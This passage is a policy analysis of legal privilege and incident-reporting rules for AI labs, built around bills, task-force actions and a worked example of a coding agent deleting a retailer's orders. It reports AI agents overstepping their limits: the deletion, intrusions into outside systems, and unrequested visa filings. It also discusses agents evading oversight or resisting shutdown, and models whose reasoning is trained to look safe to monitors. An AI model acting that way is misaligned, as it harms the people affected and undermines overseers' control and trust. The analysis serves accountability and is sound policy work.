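No public proposal seems to create a privilege specifically for the reasoning that AI models write out. The closest is a bill in Congress that would keep a lab's incident reports to the government out of lawsuits. Most other proposals would require labs to report more, and a few would also treat labs that report early more leniently.

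### The closest thing to a privilege

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), now in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require AI developers to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. It would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce considers a significant risk to national security or public safety. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

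One such event is "behavior expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight," deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. The bill doesn't mention chain of thought, but a passage in which an agent plans to get around a control seems to qualify. The bill also covers near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. It excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the model is likely to behave similarly in real use. A lab might argue that this exception covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a hacking test, but the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on an outside company.

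A plaintiff suing the lab couldn't obtain the report through discovery or show it to a jury. The same protection covers anything the lab creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. That protection doesn't clearly apply to suits against other defendants, such as a business that deployed the agent.

The words "sole purpose" would deny protection to records made for more than one purpose, resolving against the labs a question that has divided courts in the hospital cases. Plaintiffs could still get the transcript, the flag, the engineers' chat and any root-cause report that the lab used to repair the agent. An engineer who wanted protection for a frank analysis would have to write it only for the Commerce Department, where it would be of little use to the people fixing the problem.

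The bill restricts regulators more than plaintiffs. No federal, state or local agency could use the reported information to regulate the lab or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could use it to respond to a danger. The bill preserves liability that someone can prove from information "obtained independently of the report." But if Commerce shares a report with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the FTC then demands the lab's own files, a court would have to decide whether the FTC obtained those files independently.

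A lab could owe up to $2 million for each day it fails to report. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in on August 12 and told the Australian agency on September 10. If the bill had been law then and OpenAI had told Commerce on the same day as the agency, it would have been 22 days late and could have owed $44 million. But the penalty applies only if a lab knows about an event or has good reason to believe it happened. The bill doesn't require labs to monitor their models, keep transcripts or fix the problems they find, so, like the state reporting laws, it could discourage them from looking.

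### Proposals for more reporting

The main competing bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It is waiting in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes losing control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. The Commerce Department would have to limit which of its staff can read the reports, but state attorneys general could sign up to receive them. The bill would not keep a lab's records out of discovery or limit the lab's liability.

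The bill gives broad immunity to the licensed organizations that would check the largest labs. They would be liable for deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe only if they committed willful misconduct. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since liability for a catastrophe could bankrupt an auditor. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the Hugging Face intrusion was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

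Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Public debate over the draft has mostly concerned when the government may block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

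Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability even in some cases where AI helped someone create or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." He was objecting to immunity, so his statement doesn't show what Anthropic would think of a privilege.

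*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, takes a position between these. It recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. It would also have governments specify which data labs must preserve, extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious events. Labs would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them, a follow-up that the 2005 hospital law does not include.

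Other groups want a central place to send reports. The Future Society, a nonprofit, called for a national AI incident database in 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists has also supported one (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses a bigger trade in which companies would get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, the immunity would encourage companies to be open about their practices.

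In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans and colleagues took the opposing view, arguing that secrecy about safety testing makes it hard to verify labs' claims or decide who should pay when something goes wrong. They proposed more thorough safety documentation and clearer accountability, drawing on nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. On this view, labs that avoid keeping records should be required to keep them. A legislature can require logs, test results and signed decisions, but it would struggle to make engineers be candid.

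### The White House's warning and its offer

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling labs to disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put the defense official Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system for labs, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting.

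By November the task force was also discussing legal relief, though accounts differ on who would get it. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a November 12 discussion about letting banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael's standards for AI developers were a separate item. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), also relying on Reuters, stresses that the group had adopted no rule or new legal protection.

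*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent, goes further, reporting that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months and that this would help AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent gives the wrong date for the meeting, so its account deserves less weight. But the meeting probably did produce some advice on liability, because the think tank CSIS later covered the task force's "recommendations on cyberattack liability," according to Newsroom America.

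The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a lab that reports its own agent may be responsible for it. If the Reuters-based accounts are right, the task force has considered leniency for the victims and has so far offered labs only a warning. Even if Emergent's account is right, the advice concerns regulators, so an injured company could still sue and demand the lab's files. A lab would also want to know whether a report it files in month 11 would still be protected in month 13.

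### One deleted database, four designs

The retailer example shows how much the design of a protection matters. A coding agent deleted the retailer's orders on March 24, three weeks after a monitor had flagged the same reasoning in a test. A legislature could protect everything that monitoring involves, including transcripts and flags, or only people's analysis of a transcript. It could leave the lab's own files open to plaintiffs but have the lab report confidentially to a regulator. Or it could reduce penalties for labs that promptly disclose and repair problems. The table assumes that each rule applies to the deletion.

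| Design | What the retailer learns | What a regulator learns | What other labs learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full privilege | That the agent deleted its orders, but probably not that a monitor had flagged the same reasoning | Nothing, unless the law makes an exception | Only what the lab chooses to share |
| Privilege for analysis only | Both transcripts, the March 3 flag and what the lab did about it | The same, if it asks | Only what the lab chooses to share |
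| Confidential report to a regulator | Nearly everything in the lab's files, but perhaps not the report | The lab's account of the deletion | Perhaps an anonymous summary |
| Lower penalties for disclosure and repair | Nearly everything in the lab's files, and probably the disclosure | The lab's account, along with the repair | Whatever the regulator publishes |

Full privilege would go further than the hospital law, which never protects a patient's chart. A transcript resembles a chart or an infusion pump's log, since it records events as they happen, before anyone reviews them. It may also be the only good evidence of why the agent deleted the orders. If an employee of the retailer had told the agent to "clear everything and start again," the lab would want to show the jury that line. The law would then need to stop the lab from using only the transcripts that help it.

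The best argument for extending the privilege to reasoning transcripts anyway is that labs might train their models' reasoning to look safe if juries could read it. A privilege that covered only the labs' analysis of the transcripts wouldn't remove that motive. Lawmakers could instead forbid labs to penalize models for what the models write in their reasoning, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether labs complied.

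An analysis-only privilege needs a clear boundary between a fact and an opinion about it. For the March 3 flag, the facts would be the time, the category, the severity score and the engineer's decision to close it. Her reasons for closing it would be analysis. Hospitals have struggled to separate the two because nurses put both in one report, but a lab's software could store them in different fields from the start. The engineer could then write "this would be a disaster on a live database" without creating evidence the retailer could use, and that warning might have prevented the deletion.

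A lab could abuse a protection for its analysis of reasoning transcripts by letting the transcripts expire and keeping only the analysis, much as some hospitals destroyed original records after copying them into a protected system. GovAI's proposal to specify what data labs must preserve would help. The law could also stop protecting any facts in the analysis that the lab can no longer show from the original transcripts.

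The reporting bills would probably miss the deletion. The agent used access it already had and didn't hide anything, so it wouldn't seem to fit Moran's list. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control." *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill from the Canary Institute, reads the term as covering any escape from a test environment, but also calls on Congress to write that reading into the law. Even that reading probably wouldn't cover an agent that makes a terrible decision within its permissions.

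Lower penalties wouldn't have helped much here either. The engineer thought the March 3 flag was harmless, so she had nothing to disclose. After March 24 the retailer already knew its orders were gone. The EPA's discount goes only to a company that reports a violation before others would have found it, and a similar rule would have given the lab nothing. This kind of discount is better suited to hidden problems, such as an agent copying a customer's passwords without anyone noticing.

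### What the lab gains by looking and by fixing

These designs change the incentives of the invented lab from the earlier calculation. That lab expected to pay $3 million if it didn't monitor its agents, $4.5 million if it monitored them and fixed what it found, and $9 million if it monitored them and fixed nothing.

Two of the designs need further assumptions. For an analysis-only privilege, suppose the flags still help plaintiffs but the engineers' worst remarks stay private, so the chance of liability is 45%, halfway between the earlier 30% and 60%. Damages stay at $500 million. For lower penalties, suppose a regulator fines a lab $100 million after an accident but waives the fine if the lab had already disclosed and repaired the problem.

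| Design | Saving from monitoring and fixing, compared with not monitoring | Saving from fixing, once the lab has looked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | –$1.5m | $4.5m |
| Full privilege | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Privilege for analysis only | $0.75m | $2.25m |
| Confidential report to a regulator | –$1.5m | $4.5m |
| Lower penalties, with a $100m fine | $0.5m | $6.5m |
| Full privilege that the lab loses if it doesn't fix the problem | $1.5m | $7.5m |

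The confidential report does not reduce the lab's legal risk, because plaintiffs can still get the underlying records. It might still improve safety, for example if the regulator pressed the lab to make repairs.

Lower penalties give the lab a strong reason to fix problems, but they encourage monitoring only when the fine is large. The lab has a 2% chance of an accident if it doesn't monitor, so the expected fine outweighs the extra $1.5 million in liability only if the fine itself exceeds $75 million. At California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, the promise of a lower penalty is worth $20,000. Twelve months of leniency would be worth little more, because agencies have barely begun to fine labs.

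A full privilege that lapses when the lab leaves a problem unfixed has the best result in the table, but only on the assumption that everyone can tell whether the lab fixed the problem. The engineer closed the March 3 flag without changing the agent. She would call that a reasonable response to a harmless event in a test database, while the retailer would call it a failure to repair. A judge might have to read the protected file to decide, so the engineer couldn't be sure on March 3 that her notes would stay private. Similar uncertainty has weakened hospitals' trust in their own privilege. An analysis-only privilege avoids most of this dispute because it doesn't depend on whether the lab responded well.

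### Objections from the people it would affect

The retailer would object that full privilege would bar it from using the March 3 flag, its best evidence that the lab could have foreseen the deletion. Supporters would answer that the flag might not exist without the privilege. That answer is weak for the flag, which the lab's software creates automatically, but stronger for the engineer's comments, which she can easily leave out. This is a good reason to protect analysis and leave flags open to plaintiffs.

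People who aren't the lab's customers would lose more. The retailer has its own server logs and a contract, but a stranger whose medical records an agent exposed may have neither, and may not know which lab's agent did it. GovAI wants labs to make their agents easier to identify, which would at least help them find out whom to sue.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear answer for victims of hacks by AI agents, although many experts and policymakers want the companies to face consequences. A privilege would make these cases even harder. Legal uncertainty may weaken a lab's motive to avoid creating evidence, but it could also lead cautious lawyers to advise labs to stay silent.

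Houchin's objection to closed doors applies most strongly to a law that copies the hospital statute's duty of confidentiality, which fines people who knowingly disclose protected reports. A lab engineer who told a journalist about an ignored warning could face a similar fine. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act already dropped the whistleblower protections that appeared in an earlier draft. A law could keep records out of court without punishing anyone for talking about them, just as attorney-client privilege doesn't punish a client who decides to speak. It could also exempt employees who report a danger to the authorities or the public.

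As Hoefer notes, a candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and those details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. An analysis-only privilege would give plaintiffs most of the information about what failed and when the company discovered it, but withhold much of what the engineers knew. Plaintiffs' lawyers would still have reason to oppose the privilege, because what a company knew is often the most important question in a negligence case.

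### Who would collect the reports?

A patient safety organization (PSO) finds patterns that a single hospital would miss, but a leading lab runs millions of agents, so it can find patterns in its own transcripts. It would need an outside body mainly to exchange warnings with rival labs, which may have trained their agents in similar ways.

Removing a lab's name would do little to hide its identity because there are so few labs. The Canary Institute estimates in its commentary that only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's highest category. The outside body could still leave out the victim and the date and describe the failure in general terms, such as "agents that meet this error message tend to delete the database." That would be enough for another lab to test its own agents for the same failure.

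The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have the necessary access, because they could read a large lab's unredacted records. They would report to the lab and the government at least every six months, and the lab would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses. But a verifier could also refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, so engineers would have reason to treat it as an inspector, whereas a PSO works more like a consultant.

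A government agency with no power to punish labs would play a role closer to NASA's in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as an important part of the design. The federal guidance from October already invites labs to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST is the most natural candidate of the three because it sets standards and doesn't fine companies. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce shut down a dangerous model, so labs might not trust NIST to keep their reports from the rest of the department.

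Whoever administers the protection would need a secure legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order and had no power to demand documents. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telephone companies. The Canary Institute's commentary contrasts this with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports and a separate board, created by Congress, investigates crashes with subpoena power. The same division would let an AI reporting office promise confidentiality while a separate board investigated serious accidents.

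A private nonprofit could also collect the reports, as many PSOs do, but it would have to persuade companies to submit them, and companies often avoid the word "incident." According to the AI Incident Database, which catalogs AI failures, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing them as harm, and product liability could make collecting incidents harder. A law would therefore have to define a protected report by its contents and the reason it was made, since a judge could learn very little from the file's label.

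### Users' private data

Transcripts often contain information that belongs to someone else. The March 3 run was the lab's own engineering work, but a flagged transcript from a customer's account might include shoppers' addresses, and one from a chatbot might include a user's question about an illness. The model can repeat these details throughout its reasoning, which makes them hard to remove.

This supports limiting who can read a transcript, but it doesn't justify giving the lab a privilege. The retailer's transcript from March 24 contains mostly the retailer's own data, so the lab can't cite the retailer's privacy to withhold it. For another customer's transcript, a judge can order redactions, let only the lawyers read it, or have a neutral expert search it for similar behavior. The flag's date, category and severity usually reveal nothing personal, and the retailer could learn from them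 that the lab had been warned.

Privacy is a bigger problem for rules that require labs to keep records. A duty to preserve every transcript would conflict with short deletion schedules and with contracts that promise customers zero data retention. A lab could preserve only flagged transcripts. In the earlier example of 10 million runs, that would mean keeping 10,800, or about 0.1%. But the lab would lose the 200 bad runs its monitor had missed, so it couldn't find them by searching again later. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only through such a search. A reasonable compromise might be to keep nearly everything from internal tests, where few users' secrets appear, and only flagged runs from customers who haven't opted out of retention.

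Reports to the government could also expose users' personal information. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and it doesn't specifically require labs to remove that information first. A law on AI incidents could borrow the 2015 cybersecurity law's rule on removing unrelated personal information. The reports would lose little value, because an agency can usually understand why an AI agent deleted a database without knowing which customers' orders were in it.
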